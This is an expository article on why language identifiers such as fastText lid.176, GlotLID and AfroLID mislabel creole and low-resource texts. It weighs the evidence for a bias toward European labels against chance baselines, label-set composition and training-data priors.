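# Bias toward European languages in automatic language identification of creole and low-resource text

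## Language identifiers, creoles and low-resource languages

A language identifier (LID) is a program that takes a text and returns the language it is most probably in. Identifiers work well for English, French and other languages with a large presence on the internet, but less well for creoles, which are native languages that grew out of contact between speakers of several other languages. In *On Language Models for Creoles*, Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) ran fastText, an identifier from Facebook, on a Nigerian Pidgin sentence that begins "Pikin wey like to play wit wetin no dey common". fastText scored it as English with 87.46% confidence, and gave 0.23% to Portuguese and 0.03% to Yoruba, one of the large languages of Nigeria. A reader of English will recognise more than half of the quoted words, but fastText could not identify the sentence correctly because Nigerian Pidgin, which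 about 100 million people speak, is not among the languages it can return.

### What an identifier does

An identifier's label set is the fixed list of languages it can return. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design, in which developers choose a way to represent text, build a model of each language from documents in known languages, and define a function that scores how closely a new document matches each model. The identifier then returns the language with the highest score.

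Most identifiers represent text mainly through character n-grams, runs of n consecutive characters. The 3-grams of "wetin", for example, are "wet", "eti" and "tin". Languages differ in how often they use each n-gram, and a page of text is usually more than enough to tell Finnish from Italian. fastText combines learned values for a text's words and n-grams into a raw score for each label, then applies the softmax, which turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The top-k list contains the k highest-scoring labels, in order.

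Identifiers of this design must give text in a language outside their label set, called an out-of-model language, some other language's label. Louisiana Creole, which a few thousand people speak, is out-of-model for all the leading identifiers, according to *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026). Automatic translation on social media often mistakes Louisiana Creole posts for French and mistranslates them. Google Translate lets users correct the source language by hand, but only to a language it supports, which excludes Louisiana Creole. Dent and colleagues describe these identifiers as giving Louisiana Creole a prior probability of zero, meaning that they treat it as impossible before examining the text.

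Translation is one of the oldest uses of language identification. Clerks had to identify a document's language before sending it to the right translator, and translation software must do the same. The other large use is sorting text from the web. Most large training corpora for language models come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers need to sort by language. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) names FineWeb 2 and HPLT 3.0 as the two largest and linguistically broadest collections of this sort. FineWeb 2 uses the identifier GlotLID, and HPLT 3.0 uses OpenLID.

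In 2005 the computer scientist Paul McNamee called language identification "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction". Dent and colleagues note that his claim concerned long documents in European languages. The claim was well supported for such documents. A 1994 program by William Cavnar and John Trenkle correctly identified the language of 99.8% of 3,478 newsgroup documents in eight languages. Jauhiainen and colleagues point out that accuracy near 100% depends on the simplifying assumptions that each document is in a single language, there are few candidate languages, and the text is of a convenient type and length.

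Creole text on the web can be hard to identify. A post may be one line long and may switch into English or French halfway. The identifier must also choose among a hundred or more labels, one of which may belong to a language with much the same vocabulary. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight common identifiers on several kinds of text, including volunteer-labelled web text in 109 language varieties, and concluded that identification is "far from solved".

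### Pidgins, creoles and lexifiers

A pidgin is a simplified language that develops between groups with no common language. According to Lent and colleagues, a creole arises when a pidgin becomes the native language of the next generation. Many creoles have their roots in European colonialism and slavery. *CreoleVal*, by Lent, Tatariya and colleagues, describes creoles more loosely as languages that arose through contact between a diverse set of other languages. It reports that linguists disagree on whether creoles form their own family, and on whether the term indicates anything beyond a similar social history.

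A creole usually takes most of its vocabulary from one language, its lexifier, and this matters for identification. French is the lexifier of Haitian Creole, which has about 9.6 million speakers and also draws on West African languages such as Igbo, Yoruba and Fon. Nigerian Pidgin, a creole despite its name, has English as its lexifier. Like the other pidgins of West Africa, it has influences from Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. It also has a few words from Portuguese, including "pikin" (child) and "sabi" (know). Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, has about 3.5 million speakers and combines English with vocabulary and grammar from Mandarin, Cantonese, Hakka, Hokkien, Malay and Tamil. Some creoles have African lexifiers. *AfroLID* (Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues, 2022) lists Kituba, based on Kongo, and Sango, based on Ngbandi.

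Creoles share words with the lexifier but differ from it in grammar. *CreoleVal* gives an example from Chavacano, a creole of the Philippines with ties to Spanish and Tagalog. "The men saw a banana tree" is "Ya-mirá el mga ómbre un póno de ságing". A Spanish speaker would recognise "mirá" (look) and "ómbre" (man), but the verb comes first, as in Tagalog, whereas Spanish normally puts the subject first. An identifier that uses character n-grams detects the Spanish words but hardly any of the Tagalog word order.

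Spelling complicates this, because many creoles lack one fixed orthography. A text message in Haitian Creole from a collection made after the 2010 earthquake reads "Infomation sou kestion te tranble a ak lekol". "Kestion" and "lekol" come from the French "question" and "l'école". Four of the five 3-grams in "kestion" also occur in "question", but "lekol" and "l'école" have none in common. Another writer may use spellings closer to French. In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) say that creoles are particularly hard to identify because they combine shared vocabulary with unstable spelling. Speakers also choose different words. "John sibei hum sup one" and "John very buaya sia" are both Singlish for "John is so lecherous". A Chinese speaker would be more likely to use the first and a Malay speaker the second, and the only word they share is the name.

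Most creoles are low-resource languages, with little digital text available for training. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, has far more speakers than Finnish but far less text on the web. A creole without official status may have no government documents, schoolbooks or local news to collect. Some creoles are mainly spoken, and some communities regard theirs as a corrupt form of the lexifier, with names like "broken English", which discourages people from writing it. The largest Singlish corpus that Lent and colleagues found consists of some 67,000 text messages, which they judged to be much closer to Standard English than typical Singlish is.

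### The main identifiers and their label sets

The opening example used fastText's lid.176. Facebook's *Language identification* page lists the model's 176 labels, which include Haitian Creole and Chavacano but not Nigerian Pidgin or Singlish. Google has released two identifiers, CLD2 and CLD3. *Compact Language Detector 2* (Sites, 2013) lists 83 languages for CLD2, and Google's *Compact Language Detector v3 (CLD3)* page lists 107 labels, a few of them for the same language in a second script. Haitian Creole is the only creole on either list.

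Three identifiers come from university groups. Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2023) presented OpenLID in *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, and Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) presented GlotLID in *GlotLID*. AfroLID, by Adebara and colleagues, covers only African languages. According to Dent and colleagues, GlotLID had the widest coverage of creoles as of early 2025.

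| Identifier | Labels | Creoles in the label set |
|---|---|---|
| fastText lid.176 | 176 | Haitian Creole, Chavacano |
| CLD2 | 83 | Haitian Creole |
| CLD3 | 107 | Haitian Creole |
| OpenLID, version 1 | 201 | Haitian Creole, Kabuverdianu (Cape Verde), Papiamento (Dutch Caribbean), Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea), Sango (Central African Republic) |
| GlotLID | 1,665 in 2023, over 2,000 since 2024 | Many, including French Guianese, Réunion and Lesser Antillean Creole |
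| AfroLID | 517 | Nigerian Pidgin, Cameroonian Pidgin, Krio (Sierra Leone), Mauritian Creole, Seychelles Creole, Kabuverdianu, Guinea-Bissau Creole, Kituba, Sango |

Published language counts for the same tool do not always agree. CLD2's extended mode covers 161 languages, according to the *Translingual 2.0* announcement from GDELT, a project that monitors world news. OpenLID has 189 labels in version 2 and 194 in version 3, which also has a label for non-language material such as computer code.

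An identifier that covers many languages can still be unsuitable for some texts. AfroLID has no label for English, French or Portuguese, so it assigns an African label to any text in those languages. CLD2's documentation recommends it for web pages of at least 200 characters, about two sentences, and much of what people write in creoles online is shorter than that.

### Precision, recall and false positives

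Suppose a test set contains 1,000 texts, 100 in Nigerian Pidgin and 900 in English, and an identifier has labels for both languages. It labels 80 texts as Nigerian Pidgin, of which 60 are Nigerian Pidgin and 20 are English.

- Precision is the share of texts with a label that deserve it. Here it is 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of a language's texts that the identifier finds, here 60 out of 100, or 60%.
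- The false positive rate is the share of all other texts that wrongly receive the label, here 20 out of 900, or 2.2%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), which comes to 0.67.

Researchers usually summarize performance across many languages with a macro-average, which gives each language equal weight regardless of how many texts it has. An out-of-model language has a recall of zero, which is included in a macro-average over the whole test set.

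Precision depends on the mix of texts. If the same 100 Nigerian Pidgin texts are placed among 90,000 English ones, which is closer to conditions on the web, the same identifier still has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 2.2%. But it now labels about 2,000 English texts as Nigerian Pidgin, so precision falls from 75% to about 3%, and F1 falls with it. Fedorova and colleagues, following earlier work at Google, therefore regard precision and F1 on standard test sets as misleading and recommend comparing identifiers by recall and false positive rate.

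The mix of languages in a test set also determines which language the identifier over-predicts, meaning that it assigns the label to more texts than are in that language. In the small test set, it slightly over-predicts English, labeling 920 texts as English when 900 are. In the large one, it over-predicts Nigerian Pidgin about twentyfold. Label counts can therefore show a bias toward English only if one knows how many texts are in English.

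### Three kinds of error

A lexifier error occurs when an identifier labels a creole text as the creole's lexifier, as fastText did with the Nigerian Pidgin sentence. Often the creole is out-of-model and the lexifier is the nearest available label. Kargaran and colleagues treat this as one case of the "out-of-model cousin" problem, in which a language without a label receives that of a close relative. But an identifier can also make a lexifier error when it has a label for the creole, as with the 40 Nigerian Pidgin texts that the identifier above labelled as English. These errors are hard to count exactly because people who write a creole often switch into the lexifier, and a text halfway between Singlish and Standard English may have no single correct label.

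An unrelated European label is one that has no particular connection to the text. Hungarian would be an unrelated label for Nigerian Pidgin, but Portuguese would not, because the Pidgin words "pikin" and "sabi" come from Portuguese. Shared vocabulary explains little when an identifier assigns an unrelated label. In practice, related and unrelated labels can be hard to separate. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an older identifier, langid.py, to remove stray English lines from their data, they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin because the program labeled too many of its lines as English. They also exempted Shona and Southern Sotho, two Bantu languages of southern Africa that do not descend from English.

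In a reverse error, an identifier labels European text as a small language. GlotLID labelled an English line of football tags naming Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a French line about a Calvin Klein magazine as Northern Sotho. Reverse errors barely affect the figures for English or French, which have plenty of text, but they can fill a small language's corpus with text in the wrong language. Lexifier errors and unrelated European labels instead remove scarce text from the small language's corpus and mix it into millions of English or French pages, where it is hard to find.

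Some errors belong to none of these groups. When Dent and colleagues typed a sentence of Louisiana Creole into Google Translate in 2026, it detected Bambara, a West African language.

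## The evidence that European languages are over-predicted

The clearest statement that identifiers over-predict European languages on creole text is a single sentence in a 2021 paper by Lent and colleagues. They were training language models for Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Haitian Creole, and used fastText's lid.176 only to sort their training sentences. Later work on other identifiers supports part of what they saw, but the mix of languages in the label set explains a good deal of it.

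### The 2021 study

Lent and colleagues reasoned that a creole sentence resembles a mixture of the languages that shaped the creole, so a model might learn better if its training took the mixture into account. They chose a few influential languages for each creole: English, Portuguese and Yoruba for Nigerian Pidgin; English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil for Singlish; and French, Spanish and Yoruba for Haitian Creole. Adding text in these languages to the training data did not help. They then went back to the creole text alone: news in Nigerian Pidgin, text messages in Singlish, and text messages about the 2010 earthquake in Haitian Creole. They ran lid.176 on it to identify which of the chosen languages each sentence drew on.

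They printed the scores of three sample sentences. The last column below is what remains of 100% for all the other labels.

| Creole | Sample sentence | Scores for the chosen languages | Left for other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | "treat him makah lah" | English 88.19%, Malay 4.34%, Tamil 0.04%, Chinese 0.01% | 7.42% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | "Pikin wey like to play wit wetin…" | English 87.46%, Portuguese 0.23%, Yoruba 0.03% | 12.28% |
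| Haitian Creole | "Infomation sou kestion te tranble a ak lekol" | French 3.50%, Spanish 0.08%, Yoruba 0.01% | 96.41% |

Lent and colleagues thought the Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin scores were imperfect but sensible. "Makah" resembles the Malay "makan" (eat), and the Nigerian Pidgin sentence contains two words of Portuguese origin. English, the lexifier of both creoles, was the nearest label available. The scores for the Haitian Creole sentence were harder to explain, because the three chosen languages together received less than 4%. This is partly because lid.176 has a label for Haitian Creole and often returned it.

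Lent and colleagues plotted the identifier's five highest-scoring labels for each creole. They reported an apparent "bias for falsely predicting European languages", even on creole text unrelated to those languages. Some of the odd labels were not European. For example, the third most common label for Haitian Creole was Tagalog, a language of the Philippines with no historical tie to Haiti. They concluded that looking up the scores of languages known to have influenced a creole was more reliable than trusting the identifier's top five.

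This finding covers one identifier and three collections of text. It also mixes different kinds of error, since the English label for Singlish is European but expected. Lent and colleagues do not estimate how many European labels an unbiased identifier would put in the top five.

### What the labels were worth in training

Lent and colleagues then grouped sentences by the combination of languages in them, counting a language as present if its score was 0.1% or higher. Three chosen languages allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and the four chosen for Singlish allow 16. Under this rule, the Singlish sample falls in the English and Malay group, the Nigerian Pidgin sample in the English and Portuguese group, and the Haitian Creole sample in the French-only group.

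A threshold of 0.1% is very low. If lid.176 divided its confidence evenly among its 176 labels, each would receive 0.57%, more than five times the threshold. The rule also counts a language as present whether it scores 88.19% or 3.50%. A score does not measure how much of a sentence is in a language.

The groups were for a training method called distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all sentences, so a model can still do badly on a small group. The robust method concentrates on the groups with the largest errors. Lent and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and measured precision at 1, the percentage of hidden words for which its first choice was correct. As controls, they put all sentences in one group or assigned each at random to one of four groups.

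| Training on creole text only | Nigerian Pidgin | Singlish | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.72 | 53.80 | 73.15 |
| Robust, one group | 64.28 | 45.34 | 58.16 |
| Robust, random groups | 63.72 | 45.73 | 57.65 |
| Robust, groups from fastText scores | 63.58 | 44.73 | 56.94 |

Groups from fastText scores did no better than random groups. They came last for all three creoles, though never by more than about 1.2 points. This doesn't show whether the labels were good or bad, because robust training with a single group, which doesn't use the labels, was already 8 to 15 points behind ordinary training. Lent and colleagues attributed the failure of robust training to the creoles themselves, which they found to be about as stable as other languages across different collections of text. If the sentences vary little, even perfect labels would not help the robust method.

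### How many European labels to expect by chance

Whether a top five full of European languages is a sign of bias depends on how many European labels the identifier has. For lid.176, that number comes from the label list that Facebook publishes. Here, a label counts as European if the language is native to Europe. This includes Latin and regional languages such as Venetian and Mirandese. It excludes Turkish, Afrikaans, Haitian Creole, the languages of the South Caucasus, and constructed languages such as Esperanto.

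By this rule, 73 of the 176 labels are European. The count falls to 72 without Yiddish and rises to 86 with the minority languages of European Russia and the North Caucasus, such as Tatar and Chechen. Seven labels are native to Africa: Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Malagasy, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba. Adebara and colleagues count five, which matches this list without Afrikaans and Egyptian Arabic.

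The creole texts in the 2021 study all use the Latin alphabet, and an identifier seldom labels such text as a language with a different script. The plausible labels are therefore the 99 languages that use the Latin alphabet.

| Latin-alphabet labels in lid.176 | Number |
|---|---|
| Native to Europe | 64 |
| Philippines (such as Tagalog and Cebuano) | 7 |
| Constructed languages | 6 |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | 5 |
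| Africa | 5 |
| Turkish, Azerbaijani, Turkmen, Uzbek | 4 |
| Americas (Guarani, Haitian Creole, Nahuatl, Quechua) | 4 |
| Vietnamese, Kurdish, Zazaki, Fiji Hindi | 4 |

European languages make up 65% of these 99 labels, so five labels drawn at random would include 3.2 European ones on average. At least three would be European in 76% of draws, and all five in 11%. About one draw in four would include an African label.

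For Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish, English is almost certain to be among the top five predicted languages. If the other four were chosen at random, the average number of European languages would rise to 3.6. For Haitian Creole, Tagalog took one of the five places and Haitian Creole itself apparently took another, so European languages took at most three, the number expected by chance.

An identifier that fills most of its top five with European labels may therefore have no preference for them. The labels are still wrong, and even without such a preference, a text in Latin letters that lid.176 misidentifies has a 65% chance of receiving a European label. But the cause would then be the developers' choice of languages, which includes 64 European languages in the Latin alphabet and five African ones. A bias in the scoring itself would have to show up as a share of European labels above 65%, and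 the 2021 study does not test for that.

The random draw is a rough baseline because it makes Mirandese, which has a few thousand speakers, as likely as French. If the wrong labels were mostly French, Spanish and German, that pattern would be worth explaining even if the total number of European labels matched chance. The baseline also ignores how closely the text resembles each language, which is what an identifier uses to choose a label.

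### Other identifiers, with and without European labels

The English filter that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues applied to the volunteer-labelled lines in CommonLID suggests that langid.py also over-predicts English. The filter deleted every short line that langid.py labelled as English, and every longer line that it gave a probability above 0.7 of being English. They had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and Southern Sotho from the filter, as well as two European languages, Irish and Scottish Gaelic.

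The Nigerian Pidgin errors were confusions with English, its lexifier. The errors on Shona and Southern Sotho are stronger evidence of bias, because English is unrelated to either language. A comparison by Adebara and colleagues shows that langid.py has no label for Shona or Southern Sotho. It does have labels for Xhosa and Zulu, which are also Bantu languages of southern Africa, yet it returned English often enough to make the filter unusable. Irish and Scottish Gaelic are themselves European languages, so the problem for them was over-prediction of English in particular.

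This evidence has limits. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues give no error rates for the five languages, and some of the lines may have contained English words, since speakers of all five often use English too. The filter looked only for English, so it cannot show whether langid.py labelled other lines as Polish or Indonesian. About a hundred other language varieties needed no exemption, although many of them use scripts that nobody could mistake for English. However, the volunteers saw only pages that some identifier had already assigned to their language. They never saw Nigerian Pidgin pages that every identifier labelled as English, so the problem may be worse on the open web.

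AfroLID, by contrast, has no labels for French, English or Portuguese, so it cannot mistake a creole based on one of them for that language. Adebara and colleagues tested it on 100 sentences per language and examined its errors on nine creoles. It labelled some Mauritian Creole sentences as Seychelles Creole, which is also based on French, and others as Ngiemboon and Masana. These are Indigenous languages of mainland Africa, spoken in places that have little in common with Mauritius except a history of French rule. AfroLID labelled 7% of the Cameroonian Pidgin sentences as Nigerian Pidgin, and 1% of the Guinea-Bissau Creole sentences as Kabuverdianu, another creole based on Portuguese. It labelled some Kituba sentences as Yombe, a language of the same region.

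Without European labels, AfroLID mostly mistook languages for sister creoles or neighbouring languages. It made few errors, but the test set contained only African languages, which it was built for. The missing English label mattered more on Twitter. Adebara and colleagues ran AfroLID on 6,940 tweets from Africa that Twitter's identifier had marked "undefined", and asked native speakers to check some of the results. Of 28 tweets that AfroLID labelled as Nigerian Pidgin, only two were Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the others mixed English with an Indigenous language. Nigerian Pidgin was the closest label to English that AfroLID had, and AfroLID gave it to text containing English, much as other identifiers label Nigerian Pidgin as English.

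Including a label for the lexifier can also help an identifier recognize a creole. Franc, an identifier with 403 labels, covers both English and Nigerian Pidgin. On a set of hand-labeled tweets, it outperformed AfroLID on Nigerian Pidgin, though AfroLID did better on the other five languages. Adebara and colleagues suspect that Franc benefits from what it has learned about English, which would fit the Twitter result above, where AfroLID had no way to separate English from Nigerian Pidgin.

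The same study shows that Twitter's own labels were of little use for studying African languages. Twitter's identifier covered 65 languages, and Amharic was the only one that AfroLID also covers. In a sample of one million tweets from central, eastern, western and southern Africa, it labelled 110 as Amharic and left 6,940 undefined. The remaining 99.3% had other labels. This figure is not an error rate, because nobody checked those tweets and many must have been in English, French or Arabic. But the identifier did not cover Hausa or Yoruba, so any language label it gave to a tweet in either language was wrong.

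### Native American languages in Google's identifier

It is hard to test for this bias with creoles because they share so much vocabulary with European languages. Native American languages avoid this problem because none of them descends from a European language, and apart from a few loanwords there is no reason for an identifier to connect one with Czech or Irish. Several studies from 2025 tested how Google's identifier, the one behind Google Translate, labels Native American languages.

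*Visibility as Survival* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's language identifier covered over 100 languages but none of the 150 Indigenous languages of North America. *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), a study of Comanche, gives the total as over 200 and also reports no Native American language among them. Text in any of these languages was therefore out-of-model, meaning that the identifier had no correct label for it.

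In *Is It Navajo?* (2025), Yang, Ma and colleagues ran Google's identifier on 10,000 sentences in Navajo, the most widely spoken Native American language. Google returned the labels of unrelated languages. The researchers picked out eight that came up frequently, of which four are European (Icelandic, Czech, Polish and Manx) and four are West or Central African (Lingala, Wolof, Fulah and Yoruba).

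Eggleston, Cacioli and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, did the same with 120 sentences in Mohawk, Seneca, Oneida, Onondaga and Cayuga, five related languages of the northeastern United States and Canada. Of the ten most common wrong labels they list, five are European (Albanian, Czech, Icelandic, Irish and Slovak) and five are not (Hausa, Hindi, Indonesian, Turkmen and Vietnamese).

In both studies, half of the common wrong labels were European. That is less than the 65% European share of the Latin-alphabet labels in lid.176, although Google's label set is larger and its European share may well be lower. The comparison is also crude because it weights a label that Google returned thousands of times the same as a rarer one, and 120 sentences is a small sample. Still, these results don't suggest that European labels are especially likely when the text has no connection with Europe.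 Neither list includes English, French or Spanish, the European languages that Native Americans are most likely to mix with their own.

Google's identifier always gave Mohawk and Navajo text a label, but it marked all of the roughly 5,000 Cherokee sentences that Eggleston and colleagues submitted as "undetermined". When the right label is missing, giving no label is the best result available, since it keeps Cherokee text out of the Czech or Icelandic collections and avoids a nonsensical translation. Eggleston and colleagues instead regard the result as a complete failure, and argue that the identifier should at least have mistaken Cherokee for some other language. The likely reason for the difference is the script. Cherokee has its own syllabary, dating from the early 19th century, whose characters do not occur in text in other languages. Dent and colleagues point out that this makes Cherokee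 trivial to identify for any program that has a label for it. Mohawk and Navajo use the Latin alphabet, which they share with dozens of European and African languages.

Another test in the Navajo study shows what happens when a related language is among the labels. Yang and colleagues trained their own small classifier with nine labels, Navajo and the eight languages above. They gave it 107 sentences from four Apache languages, which are related to Navajo but had no labels of their own.

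| Apache language | Sentences | Labelled as Navajo |
|---|---|---|
| Western Apache | 25 | 96% |
| Mescalero Apache | 32 | 100% |
| Jicarilla Apache | 13 | 92% |
| Lipan Apache | 37 | 62% |

The classifier labelled 91 of the 107 sentences as Navajo. Of the other 16 labels, four were European languages and four were African. Yang and colleagues present the Navajo labels as a strength, because they show that the classifier can recognise the language family. But they are also the same error as labelling Nigerian Pidgin as English, except that no European language is involved. The share labelled as Navajo was lowest for Lipan Apache, which belongs to a different branch of the family from Navajo. Jicarilla Apache is in the same branch as Lipan, yet the classifier labelled 92% of its sentences as Navajo, though there were only 13 of them.

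### European languages or well-resourced languages

English and French are European, and they also have more text on the web than almost any other language. When an identifier labels Nigerian Pidgin as English, either fact could explain the error, as could the vocabulary that the two languages share. The study of Comanche tested how accurately the language model GPT-4o identified Comanche and English text, and attributed the large gap in accuracy to a bias toward high-resource languages. But because the study compared Comanche only with English, a bias toward European languages would have produced the same result.

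Some of the evidence suggests that the bias is toward well-resourced languages rather than European ones. Irish and Scottish Gaelic are European languages with little text, and langid.py labelled their lines as English. Lent and colleagues suggest that Yoruba scored so low on Nigerian Pidgin and Haitian Creole, both of which it influenced, because it has less text than the other languages they chose. The wrong labels for the Iroquoian languages include Indonesian and Vietnamese, which are well-resourced but not European.

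The Navajo results suggest that identifiers do not simply favour well-resourced languages. Frequent labels for Navajo text included Manx, Wolof, Fulah and Lingala, which are all low-resource languages. The Manx Wikipedia has about 7,000 articles, compared with about 800,000 in the Indonesian one. Louisiana Creole has been mistaken for both high- and low-resource languages. Social media platforms often identify it as French, and Google Translate identified one sentence as Bambara. When a language has a close relative, resemblance probably determines the label in most cases, and the remaining labels probably depend on smaller details of spelling and training data.

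A direct test of whether the bias is toward European languages or toward languages with much text would need four kinds of label: European languages with much text (French, Polish), European languages with little (Manx, Venetian), other languages with much text (Indonesian, Vietnamese, Turkish), and other languages with little (Guarani, Kapampangan). lid.176 has all four, so the test needs no new identifier. The test text should be in the Latin alphabet and in languages unrelated to any label, such as Navajo or Mohawk. For each kind of label, the test would divide the number of texts assigned to it by the number of labels of that kind. If Indonesian and Turkish receive about as many texts as French and Polish, while Manx receives as few as Guarani, the bias is toward languages with much text. If Manx and Venetian receive clearly more than Guarani and Kapampangan, the amount of text does not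 fully explain the bias toward European languages.

Retraining the same identifier with equal amounts of text for every language would be a stronger test, because it would change the resources but not the languages. Adebara and colleagues came close to this with AfroLID, which they trained on up to 5,000 sentences per language, but AfroLID covers only African languages, so it has no European labels to compare.

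Creoles with African lexifiers provide another check. Kituba is based on Kongo, so an identifier that has labels for Kongo and French but not for Kituba should return Kongo if it picks the most similar language, and French if it favors European or well-resourced languages. The nearest existing result is for Franc, which does have a label for Kituba. On the test set of Adebara and colleagues, its F1 was 19 out of 100 for Kituba and 30 for Sango, which is based on Ngbandi, against 82 for Nigerian Pidgin and 83 for Seychelles Creole. An identifier can clearly do badly on a creole without a European lexifier, but having one did not guarantee a good score, since Franc scored zero on Kabuverdianu. These scores do not show which labels Franc returned instead, and those labels are needed to tell whether its errors favor European languages.

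## Why the guess falls on a European language

An identifier's answer depends on which languages have a label, what text its developers trained it on, how it breaks a text into pieces, and which alphabet the text uses. Each of these can move a wrong guess toward a European language or a non-European one. lid.176 is the easiest identifier to use as an example, because its developers have described its design and the over-prediction that Lent and colleagues reported was in its output.

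### Step 1: the label set

lid.176 has no label for Nigerian Pidgin, so it usually gives a Nigerian Pidgin text the label of a relative.

The guess can also fall on a related language that is not European. In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google ran an identifier with 224 labels on about 100 billion web documents. Most of the text it labelled as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in the Arabic alphabet. The identifier had labels for both languages, but in practice these covered only Cyrillic, the script of all their training text. Uyghur, a related language of western China, is normally written in the Arabic alphabet, so its label was the closest match.

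Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, had the same problem. Version 2 of OpenLID learned Serbian only in Cyrillic, and Fedorova and colleagues report that it labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues used this version to sort web pages for the HPLT 3.0 corpus, then asked native or fluent speakers to check samples in 23 languages. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) estimates that 66% to 75% of the documents labelled as Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. For English, French and German, the estimate was at most 1%.

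Identifiers can also mislabel other languages as a creole. Google's identifier had a label for Guinea-Bissau Creole, but when human raters checked a sample of the sentences with that label, none were in the language. Caswell and colleagues point to confusion with its lexifier, Portuguese, and with Papiamento, a related Caribbean creole that had no label of its own.

A language that is missing from an identifier's label set receives a European label when its nearest listed relative is European. This is usually the case for a creole based on English, French or Portuguese, unless the label set includes a sister creole. Kargaran and colleagues gave GlotLID as many labels as their data allowed, partly to reduce these errors. Adding labels lowers accuracy, but not by much. In van der Goot's *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* (2025), the best of five kinds of identifier scored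 96.1% on a set of 1,000 languages when it had labels only for those, and 94.4% on the same languages when it had 2,034 labels.

A web language identifier must also label text in languages that have no relative in its label set, and text that is not in any language, such as computer code, broken character encodings and lists of links. A few labels collect much of this noise and many of the unlisted languages, which Fedorova and colleagues call the "trash bin" phenomenon. In HPLT 3.0 this happened to Ligurian, the regional language of Genoa, even though the developers had removed noise with hand-written rules and discarded labels with a confidence score below 0.5.

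Most of the known trash bins are labels for non-European languages, though Ligurian is an exception. In the Google crawl, 93% of the text labelled as Dimli, a language of eastern Turkey, contained fragments of web page code. Garbled PDF files made up 91% of the text labelled as Varhadi, from western India, and 75% of the text labelled as Yucatec Maya. One of van der Goot's identifiers often returned Yakkha, a language of Nepal, because the Yakkha training data contained computer code. A label seems to become a trash bin because of some accident in its training text, and small languages are more vulnerable because they have less clean text to outweigh it. The Tagalog labels that lid.176 gave to Haitian Creole text messages may be another example, but nobody has checked.

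Version 3 of OpenLID has a label for non-language material, such as computer code, but this label does not help with unlisted languages such as Louisiana Creole. A Louisiana Creole post is language, and it resembles French far more than it resembles code.

A language identifier can return only the labels it has. If a text's language has no relatives among them, it is uncertain which label the text will receive, but a European one is most likely with lid.176, because a high share of its labels are European.

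### Step 2: the training data

Facebook says it trained lid.176 on text from Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a website where volunteers write and translate example sentences) and SETimes (a collection of news from south-eastern Europe). Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) built the identifier to sort Common Crawl by language, and report in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* that the Wikipedia text came to 400 million tokens (roughly, words).

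The size of a Wikipedia edition is not proportional to the number of people who speak its language. Grave and colleagues counted 1.38 billion tokens in the German edition and 40 million in the Hindi one, although Hindi has several times as many speakers. Only 82 editions had more than 10 million tokens, so at least 94 of the 176 languages in the label set did not. SETimes adds text only for English and languages from one part of Europe.

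Facebook has not published how many training sentences each label received. Caswell and colleagues report that lid.176's developers did not repeat text in small languages or give it extra weight (upsampling). They expect the model to miss much of the text in those languages as a result.

Bayes' rule explains why the mix matters. For a text X and a language ℓ, it is

P(ℓ | X) = P(X | ℓ) × P(ℓ) / P(X)

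P(ℓ) is the prior probability of the language. P(X | ℓ), the likelihood, is the probability that a writer using the language would produce this text. P(ℓ | X) is the probability of the language once the text is known. P(X) is the same for every language, so the identifier returns the language with the largest P(X | ℓ) × P(ℓ).

Dent and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented numbers for English and a rare language.

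| | English | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.40 | 0.000001 |
| Likelihood of the text | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.00004 | 0.00000001 |

The text fits the rare language 100 times better than it fits English, yet the product for English is 4,000 times larger. The rare language would have to fit 400,000 times better for the products to be equal. This is most likely when the text is practically impossible in English, for example because it is in a different script.

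A longer text would help. If the text were three times as long, with each third fitting the rare language 100 times better and counting as independent evidence, the rare language would fit 100³ = 1,000,000 times better overall and would be chosen. A one-line post seldom contains that much evidence.

Developers can shrink the head start by changing the mix of training text. Caswell and colleagues gave every language the same amount of text. Burchell and colleagues chose a compromise for OpenLID, sampling each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 0.3. Their largest language, English, had 7.5 million lines and their smallest, South Azerbaijani, had 532, so this method reduced the ratio between them from about 14,000:1 to about 18:1. The table applies both methods to Dent and colleagues' example.

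| Training mix | Head start of English | Winner, if the text fits the rare language 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| True shares | 400,000 to 1 | English, by 4,000 to 1 |
| Shares to the power 0.3 | 48 to 1 | Rare language, by 2 to 1 |
| Equal amounts | None | Rare language, by 100 to 1 |

The compromise is just enough to reverse the result here. Balancing also makes the identifier mislabel English text as small languages more often. Dent and colleagues add that, even with partial balancing, text without clear clues still tends to receive the label of a dominant language, while the label of a rare language can come to depend on a few superficial features that also occur in noise.

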